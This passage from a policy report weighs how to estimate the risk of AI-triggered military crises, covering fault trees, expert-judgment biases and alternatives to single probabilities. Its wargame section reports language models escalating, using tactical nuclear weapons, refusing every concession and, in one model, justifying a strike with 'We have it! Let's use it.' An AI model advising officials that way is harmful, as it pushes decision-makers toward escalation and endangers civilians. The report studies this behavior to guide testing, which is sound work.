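None of the disclosed incidents caused an international crisis, but they are poor evidence for the tree's 1% because Anthropic doesn't report any on a Chinese government network. The 1/(n + 2) rule would give 1% only after about 100 intrusions into a rival's network without a crisis. States constantly break into each other's networks without causing one, which suggests that 1% may be too high for an agent that only copies files. It may be far too low for an agent that disables a command network.

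### Language models in simulated crises

Officials might also ask AI systems for advice after an incident, which could change the chance that it becomes a crisis. Several teams have tested what language models do in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike, and ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models.

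All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began peacefully. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions and once justified this with "We have it! Let's use it."

Simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model from Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write private notes on de-escalation before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.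 But if adding fewer than 50 words can halve the escalation score, the advice an official gets may depend on wording that nobody thought important.

Lamparth and his co-authors also had GPT models simulate whole teams of experts playing their game about the misfiring weapon. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they recommended.

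Newer models have produced more alarming results in a more competitive game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in about 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

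Payne's game also has a feature that resembles an AI-triggered crisis. The program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and revealed the change only to that model. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had raised GPT-5.2's move to that level.

The results were much milder in a test without a winner. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Every question was repeated five times, yielding about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

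| Study | What the percentage counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5, peaceful start | Actions | 0.2% |
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base, peaceful start | Actions | 7% |
| Payne, three models | Games with any tactical use | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues, eight models | Answers in escalation scenarios | Under 2% |

Part of the gap between Payne's 95% and the 2% in the last row arises because each game gives models many chances to choose nuclear use. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time at each move, independently, 47% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, since Payne's players were trying to win and sometimes faced certain defeat at a deadline. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often models would recommend nuclear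 use when an official asks a question.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts in the benchmark, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a game against a rival without nuclear weapons, and some recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

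None of these studies can supply a probability for the fault tree. They begin with countries already in conflict or competing for power, so they don't show how often incidents happen. They measure what a model recommends, which an official could ignore. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, but those experts were playing a game. Each result also applies only to a particular model version and its settings, and models go out of date quickly. The studies are more useful for finding which conditions, such as deadlines, make a model's advice more dangerous. Militaries could test their own systems under those conditions.

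### What AI changes in the calculation

The tree's crisis rate is unlikely to stay constant, because a military can update an AI model overnight or send ten times as many drones to sea within a year. If the rate began at 0.017 a year and doubled every year, the chance of a crisis within five years would be 41%, compared with 8% at a constant rate. The rate could also fall quickly if developers fixed a fault in every copy of a model at once.

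AI also makes safeguards more likely to fail together. Suppose a commander checks a false warning with the same model that produced it, and that this raises the chance of a dangerous reaction from 2.5% to 25%. The false-warning branch would then produce 0.02 crises a year, more than the other two branches combined. The check might also give the commander false reassurance. To notice the problem, an analyst would have to know which model each office uses, and organization charts don't usually show that.

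Fault trees normally treat failures as random accidents, but an opponent can cause an AI system to fail and can choose when. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties could hack or spoof AI-based early warning. Developers would also have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because no large set of real nuclear attacks exists. Anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would send false data during a crisis, when it would do the most damage. The average peacetime failure rate is therefore a poor guide to this risk.

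A fault tree that includes only the ways AI can cause an alarm will overstate the net risk, because AI could also prevent crises. Software that recognizes a launch or a harmless rocket faster would give leaders more time. In a model by Barrett and colleagues, a false report of missiles from submarines near the United States has about a 40% chance of still being unexplained at the deadline in a crisis. If operators took half as long to explain an alarm, that chance would fall to about 18%. Faster software helps only if officers trust it when it is right. Horowitz expects military AI to pass through an early period of too much trust and then one of too little, before people learn what the systems can do.

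Horowitz argues that how much a government automates its nuclear systems depends mainly on second-strike confidence, its belief that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept an unreliable system in exchange for speed, while a confident state has little reason to. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to make this trade than the United States.

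If this is right, the rates in the tree depend on what the rival does. Better American tracking of Chinese missile launchers could make China less confident that its arsenal would survive a first strike and encourage it to automate early warning, which would make false warnings more likely to lead to a crisis. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make such tracking reliable enough for a first strike, but a government may worry well before that point. China is also enlarging its arsenal, which by the same argument should make it less willing to take risks with AI. Horowitz acknowledges that there is almost no direct evidence for the argument yet, and secrecy about AI in nuclear command will make it hard to test.

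### Deciding whether AI was the cause

Even with a complete record of incidents, analysts would need a rule for deciding which ones AI triggered. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help it hit targets much faster. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

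This strike, like the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, happened during a war already under way. But investigators would face the same question about the cause of a similar strike in peacetime, and their answer would depend on the rule they used to assign causes.

| Rule for calling an event AI-triggered | Minab |
|---|---|
| The military was using an AI-enabled targeting system | Yes |
| The AI system made the error | Disputed |
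| The strike would not have happened without AI | Unknown |

The first rule would count almost every strike by a military that uses Maven, and would soon cover most of modern warfare. The second is too narrow, because software can process an old record correctly and still help kill people by moving it through the system faster than anyone can check it. Kahn and colleagues note that one Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting unit that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With a smaller staff, fewer people could notice that a building on the list was a school. The third rule comes closest to what governments want to know, but applying it requires knowing what a slower, larger staff would have done with the same intelligence, which nobody can observe.

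Similar disputes surround Lavender, a system Israel has used to suggest targets in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. On that account, the commanders are responsible for the errors, even though the software produced the names.

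The choice of rule can change the tree as much as any of the uncertainties above. Suppose a military had 20 harmful incidents in a year while using AI. Investigators might find that the software made an error in six of them and that only two would not have happened without it. Depending on the rule, an analyst could put the annual rate at 20, six or two. If investigators recorded what the software produced, what information it had, and what each person did with the result, analysts could apply any of the three rules later. Investigators would need the system's logs, and after a strike like Minab both the military and the company that built the software have reasons to keep those private.

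## Biases in expert estimates of rare events

Most of the inputs in that fault tree were round numbers, which a real panel would replace with expert judgments. Psychologists have measured errors in such judgments for decades. Many of their subjects were students answering everyday questions, so the sizes of the errors are only a rough guide to those that nuclear and AI specialists would make. The direction of each bias is more useful, although some biases would raise an estimate of the probability of AI-triggered crises and others would lower it.

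### Ranges that are too narrow

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews experiments in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, such as a failure rate. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Specialists can do just as badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent.

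People are also too sure of single answers. In one experiment, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1. A new group did somewhat better after a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, but its answers at odds of 50 to 1 or higher were still right only 83% of the time.

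Suppose an expert is 98% sure that the annual probability of an AI-triggered crisis lies between 0.1% and 2%, but the expert's 98% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range should be about 2.2 times as wide on that scale, from about 0.02% to 13%. The midpoint stays the same, but the upper limit rises more than sixfold, so a government that planned for 2% at worst would be seriously underestimating how high the probability could be.

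The best-supported correction is to measure each expert's overconfidence on seed questions, then widen that expert's ranges or reduce their weight. The warning about lectures suggests that training alone won't be enough.

### Causes missing from the list

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants divided 100 failures among the branches. Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed, so they should have assigned those branches' failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only some of them there.

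| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still accounted for less than half of what was missing. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree but didn't adjust fully. In a second study by the 1978 team, people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

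This bias would make an estimate of AI-triggered crises too low. The three branches of the tree in the previous section add up to 0.017 crises a year. Suppose other causes account for 47% of all crises, the share the first group of students should have given to "other", but a panel estimates 14%, as those students did. The panel's total would be 0.020 crises a year instead of 0.032.

Slovic and colleagues also list what experts tend to overlook in complex systems, including how people respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on the flood plain, so average yearly losses went up. A reliable remote shutdown for drones might likewise encourage navies to send them closer to one another's ships.

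In the experiments, the amount of detail under a branch made little difference once the branch was on the list, so a long list with one line per cause should reduce the bias about as well as an elaborate diagram. It would help if the list came from people who take no part in the estimating, including engineers from both countries who know how their own systems have failed.

### Splitting an event into named parts

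Longer lists can also distort estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of car problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

Tversky and Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. If s(A) is the support that a person finds for one possibility and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

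P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of A reminds people of evidence they would otherwise overlook, which increases s(A). People therefore rate death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes".

Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested whether people judge an outcome more likely after considering specific ways it could occur. The participants were 32 people with experience planning searches for lost hikers and hunters. They first estimated the chance that a missing deer hunter was still inside the search area. Half then considered five ways he could have left, and raised their estimate that he had left by about four percentage points. The other half considered five segments inside the area and lowered that estimate by almost three. Only 11 of the 32 showed the effect, but highly experienced planners were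 no less prone to it. Hill thinks it may help explain why search teams are often slow to look outside the area they first drew.

A panel that considers twenty detailed ways for AI to start a crisis would therefore probably give a higher total than one asked a single question. Support theory suggests that organizers can offset this by describing the peaceful outcomes in as much detail as the dangerous ones. Suppose the support is 1 for a crisis and 19 for no crisis, which gives a probability of 5%. If naming several kinds of crisis raises the first number to 1.5, the probability becomes 7.3%. The organizers could then name several ways for an incident to end quietly, such as an apology, a call between defense ministers or a decision to say nothing in public. If this raises the second number to 28.5, the probability returns to 5%. Real estimates won't balance this exactly, so the organizers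 should also ask for the total in one question and have the panel explain any gap between that answer and the sum of the parts.

The way causes are listed affects the estimate, since omitting causes lowers it and splitting them raises it. The experiments don't show which list gives the most accurate estimate, because nobody counted the actual reasons why cars failed to start.

### The pull toward equal shares

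Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people's probability estimates depend on how many possibilities the question suggests. Asked for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than any other day of the week, people consider two possibilities, and their answers drift toward one-half. Asked for the chance that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they think of seven days, and their answers drift toward one-seventh. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

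In five studies, reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen found that people's estimates are biased toward giving every listed option the same probability. They think people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject weakened the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Asking for a lower and an upper probability doesn't remove the bias either, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

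*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a reported probability as a mixture of a person's real belief and an equal split. In simplified form, with K options and a weight w on the equal split,

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / K

Sisson's list has seven ways for a crisis to start, so the equal share is about 14%. An expert might believe that 60% of crises would come from identifiable software errors and 1% from natural interference such as solar storms. With w at 0.3, that expert would report 46% and 5%. Software errors still rank first, but they now look about nine times as likely as natural interference instead of 60 times. A government that divided its budget in proportion to the reported numbers would spend five times as much on natural interference as the expert's beliefs justify.

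The grouping of initiators also affects the estimates. Three of Sisson's seven initiators are technical failures, so an expert who had no idea which was likeliest and split the probability evenly would give technical failure 43%. If she had put all technical failures in one row beside the four kinds of government use, the same expert would give them 20%.

This bias seems to have affected some of the nuclear forecasts. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave each of the three kinds of nuclear detonation a probability of about 1%, and participants spread the risk of catastrophe fairly evenly across five rivalries. They may believe that these dangers are about equal. But the detonations were separate questions, so many experts may instead be reluctant to write anything below 1%. On a long list, that reluctance would greatly raise the total. Twenty independent causes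 estimated at 1% each give a combined probability of 18%, however unlikely most of them really are.

The most practical correction is to group the same events differently for different people and measure how much their answers vary. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) go further by using a model to estimate and correct the bias. The model also allows for carryover, in which people's earlier answers influence their later ones, and would be worth trying on any long online survey of crisis risks.

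### Vivid scenarios

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave 0.14% on average. The other group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

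The invasion would be a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman think that people assess how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both happening.

Experts could therefore give a higher probability to "a drone swarm blinds an American destroyer off Taiwan, and both countries put nuclear forces on alert" than to "both countries put nuclear forces on alert". An analyst who added up several estimates like the first would get a total that was too high. The same tendency to believe a good story may partly explain why participants in the Carnegie workshops assigned so much of the risk to one favored path.

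The workshops' use of detailed scenarios was not in itself this mistake, because participants were estimating what would happen if the scenario occurred. The risk is that someone later quotes the result as the probability that both the scenario and the outcome will happen.

Showing people that one event contains the other can help. In another Tversky and Kahneman experiment, on die-roll bets, 76% of students accepted the correct argument when they saw it beside a tempting but wrong one. A similar argument was much less persuasive on a question about a woman's personality and career. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors mostly disappear when people think in counts instead of probabilities, and Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the long dispute that followed. *Support Theory* provides partial evidence for Gigerenzer's view, since splitting an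 event into parts inflated judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability. A crisis panel could first imagine 1,000 versions of the next five years and estimate in how many both sides go on nuclear alert, and only then estimate how many of those alerts begin with a drone.

### Percentages, odds and reference risks

Slovic and colleagues describe a study that asked people in different ways how deadly influenza is. People who estimated deaths per 100,000 cases gave an average of 393. Others were told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their average estimate was 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000, which was much closer to the real figure of about 1.

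The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it asked the public about human extinction. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and saw the odds of some familiar unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. The examples were introduced along with the odds format, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

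An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among participants in its 2022 tournament, because the experts already had views on these subjects and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it on those participants. If specialists showed even a thousandth of the effect, it would matter more than most of the other biases here.

Asking for percentages probably raises experts' estimates of AI-triggered crises, because people treat 1% as the smallest number available. Asking for odds and showing the risk of being killed by lightning for comparison lowers them. An organizer could randomly assign half the panel to each format, include reference risks both more and less likely than the plausible answers, and publish the two sets of results side by side. If the results differed tenfold, readers ought to know that the panel's estimates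 depended that much on the format.

### Who answers, and who speaks first

People who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 specialists put the annual risk of an AI-triggered crisis at 10% and the other 700 put it at 1%. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second reply, the survey gets 120 answers of 10% and 105 of 1%. The median answer would be 10%, although 70% of the specialists put the risk at 1%.

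The 22.5% response rate in this example is realistic. About 21% of the specialists whom Williams and colleagues emailed in 2024 finished the first survey, and a 2022 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 17%. In the 2022 tournament, members of the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing human extinction as a priority, were overrepresented among the experts.

The way experts are selected can also lower an estimate. Organizers choose superforecasters for their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or so, and on many of those the right answer is that nothing dramatic happens. This may favor people who tend to expect continuity. Members of an official US-China panel might similarly be chosen because they are known for reassuring both governments.

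The best remedy for selection bias is to draw a random sample from a list of specialists and send one short question to those who don't reply. If their estimates are much lower than the other participants', the organizers can reweight the results. Paying participants well also helps, because it gives specialists who aren't worried about the risk a reason to take part.

Once the panel meets, its members influence one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with it about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious, but did so much less when they could write their answers privately. The pressure to conform may be stronger on a panel discussing escalation, because the questions are harder and a junior officer has more to lose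 by contradicting a general than a student has by contradicting strangers.

Pressure to conform mostly makes a panel look more certain than it is, while pushing its answer toward what its senior members think. The evidence is mixed, since participants in the 2022 tournament debated online for months and hardly changed their estimates. A face-to-face meeting of two national delegations would probably produce more pressure. The standard correction is to collect private, anonymous estimates before and after the discussion.

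### The chance that the model is wrong

An analyst could avoid every bias above and still have built the wrong model. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The real probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

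Serious flaws in scientific papers aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the best-known ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Physicists can also get the model wrong even when they understand the theory. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, because its designers had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

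Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of disaster below two in a billion a year, using an argument that needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the whole argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

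The same problem would affect a calculation that put the annual chance of AI causing an accidental launch at 1 in 100 million because five safeguards would all have to fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analyst missed a fault shared by all five, and that the annual risk would then be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the calculated figure.

The correction matters much less for more likely events. Suppose a model puts the annual probability of a crisis at 1% and has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the right answer in that case could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the overall probability is between 0.9% and 1.9%. The true risk could also be either higher or lower than the estimate, whereas almost any mistake in an estimate of one in a billion means that the true risk is higher.

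One objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the correction would apply to everything, without end. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. They also accept that their own reasoning could be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that it is, the report's estimate of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million.

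Their practical advice suits a crisis model. Different teams should build the model separately, and a "red team" should try to show that the danger is greater than the others think. Analysts should also test the model against smaller events. For example, the tree in the previous section assumes one false warning a year, and a military could check that number against its own records before a crisis.

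### Observers and the record of survival

The collider analysis had another flaw that bears on nuclear war. Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because natural collisions at higher energies happen all the time and have not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, five years after the American collider in question began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone able to discuss the matter would be living on a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound on the risk, less than one in a trillion a year, was still reassuring.

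Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the idea to catastrophes in general. They argue that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of any event that would leave nobody to record it. Let P be the probability that the catastrophe happened during some period, and s the chance that an observer would still exist if it did. Someone looking back would then see a catastrophe with probability

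sP / (1 − P + sP)

which is always lower than P if s is less than 1. The table applies this to the eighty years without nuclear war, on the assumption that s is 10%.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 peaceful years | Chance that an observer looks back on 80 peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The correction reduces the odds by which the peaceful record favors an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% from about 2:1 to 1.1:1, so the record provides almost no evidence for choosing between them. The correction matters more for high risks. The odds favoring 0.1% over 5% fall from about 56:1 to about 7:1.

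This correction may be too large, because a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, including some who could write about it. If s is one-half, the odds in favor of 0.1% over 1% are still about 1.6 to 1.

A deeper objection is that survival may be good evidence of safety even when nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have noticed being shot dead, but his survival still needs explaining, and he should infer that the marksmen probably meant to miss. By the same reasoning, eighty years of peace are some evidence that the world is fairly safe.

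Some philosophers also think a person is more likely to exist in a world with more observers. Under this rule, each figure in the last column has to be multiplied by the share of observers who survive in that world. For a 1% annual risk, that is 0.89 × 0.50, or about 0.45, the same figure as before the correction, so the effect disappears. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, so an analyst can reasonably calculate the odds both ways.

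Survivorship bias doesn't distort the record of most AI-triggered crises, because incidents such as drone collisions and mistaken cyberattacks leave plenty of witnesses, although secrecy distorts the record in other ways. The correction for survivorship bias applies only to the most extreme escalation, including a launch by leaders on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of such a launch from occasions when leaders didn't launch, which are the occasions people survive to count.

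### Why experts and superforecasters differ

Several of these biases could explain why the median nuclear expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Worried people may be more likely to become experts. Experts also know the close calls in detail, which makes the next one easier to imagine. Superforecasters have more practice with small numbers and may be more willing to go below 1%. In the 2024 survey, the superforecasters' probabilities for the three kinds of detonation differed by a factor of ten, while the experts' were nearly equal.

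The experts might also know more than the superforecasters. They may understand that a safeguard that looks solid from outside depends on one tired officer, while superforecasters rely on the fact that nuclear war hasn't happened. Expecting the future to resemble the past works well on most questions but fails on the rare events that matter here.

No single explanation fits all the evidence. In the 2026 survey of AI risks, the median superforecaster gave a higher probability of a serious AI-caused event than the median expert. If experts gave higher estimates only because worried people choose the field, their estimates should be higher for every danger, including this one.

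An experiment could separate some of the explanations. Organizers could randomly assign half of each group to answer in percentages and half to answer in odds shown beside known risks. If the experts' median fell close to 1% in the second format while the superforecasters' barely moved, the format would account for much of the gap. If neither group's median moved, the gap would look more like a real disagreement. Either result would only help explain why the groups differ, and both groups could still be wrong.

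Waiting for the outcome won't soon settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. If nothing happens by 2045, that will favor the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 5% by odds of only 1.04 to 1. A better plan is to look for earlier events on which the two groups disagree. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such a method, called conditional trees, on questions about the risks of advanced AI. It is a way to find the questions whose answers would be most informative about a more distant outcome.

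Suppose the organizers found a set of independent questions about military incidents to which experts gave 30% and superforecasters 10%. If the experts were right, it would take about 20 such questions on average to favor them by odds of 20 to 1. If the superforecasters were right, it would take about 26. The organizers could manage this over a few years, especially if the questions covered several regions and kinds of system. The results would show which group better understands how often incidents happen, but they would be weaker evidence of which group better understands what presidents do afterward, where neither has been tested.

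On the 2022 tournament questions resolved so far, experts forecast the pace of AI progress more accurately, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. An estimate of AI-triggered crises should therefore probably rely on experts for how quickly armed forces will adopt AI systems and what those systems will be able to do. There is no comparable reason to prefer either group on whether an incident would lead to war.

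### Directions and corrections

| Bias | Likely effect on estimates of AI-triggered crises | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Ranges too narrow, so the worst case looks too mild | Test experts on seed questions, then widen their ranges |
| Missing causes | Too low | Ask people outside the panel to list causes, with a line for each |
| Splitting into named parts | Too high | Ask for the total separately, and describe peaceful outcomes in equal detail |
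| Pull toward equal shares | Unlikely causes too high, likely ones too low | Give different people different groupings |
| Vivid scenarios | Specific stories too high | Ask about the broad event first, in counts out of 1,000 |
| Answer format | Percentages push up; odds beside tiny risks push down | Assign formats at random and publish both results |
| Selection of participants | Too high if worried people reply more; too low if organizers favor people who expect continuity | Sample at random and follow up with people who don't reply |
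| Social pressure | Pulled toward senior members, with too little spread | Collect private, anonymous estimates before and after discussion |
| Model error | Very small probabilities far too low | Build independent models and have a red team attack them |
| Observer selection | High risks of nuclear war look less plausible than they should; ordinary crises unaffected | Calculate with and without the correction, since its validity is disputed |

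## Ranges, bounds and other alternatives to a single probability

Even after correcting for all these biases, a panel could produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and a single figure would hide how little its members know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking about the strength of the evidence as well as the probability. The brief covers AI catastrophes in general, but its methods would work the same way for military crises.

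Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of wargames, but playing more games wouldn't tell experts how closely a real crisis would resemble them. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance and that a single probability expresses ignorance badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that numerical estimates of human extinction from AI are not justified well enough to guide policy. Their argument is less persuasive for AI-triggered crises, because drone collisions and network intrusions already happen and analysts can count some of them.

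### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn imagines a six-sided die. An observer has seen a star on one side and nothing on two others, and the last three sides are hidden. One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. The evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, since one of the six sides is known to have a star. Lohn calls this lower figure Belief. The probability could be as high as 4/6, since all three hidden sides might also have stars, and this upper figure is the Plausibility.

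An expert's view of a crisis can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Sun's view that the probability of an AI-triggered crisis is incalculable would be written as 0, 0 and 1, which gives a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100%.

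Very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. An expert with C at 0.25 and N at 0.75 puts the probability of a crisis at 25%, and so does an almost entirely ignorant expert with C at 0.001 and N at 0.003. The formula assumes that the unknown part of the evidence resembles the known part, which is hard to justify when only 0.4% of the evidence is known. If the second expert split the ignorance evenly between crisis and no crisis, the probability would be about 50%.

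The reverse is also possible. Lohn cites a study in which people concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and skeptics put it at 0.1%, and shows that both groups could have the same Belief. The median nuclear expert and the median superforecaster in the 2024 survey, at 5% and 1%, could also agree about the evidence for a catastrophe:

| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
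| Expert | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Superforecaster | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 1% |

In that case they would disagree only about how much reassurance the safeguards and the long peace provide. Nobody knows whether this is so, because the survey had no question about it. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

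### Combining conflicting evidence

These methods are meant for evidence from sources that may be unreliable. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. The chance that only Mrs. Peacock is reliable is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. The chance that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 15%, and the chance that neither is reliable is 5%. The remaining 60% falls on both being reliable, which is a conflict because they can't both be right if there was only one killer.

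Dempster's rule, the standard method, discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 50% that Mustard did it. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and leaves the Belief at 20%. An intelligence agency would face the same choice between rules if one source blamed a drone collision on faulty software and another on an order.

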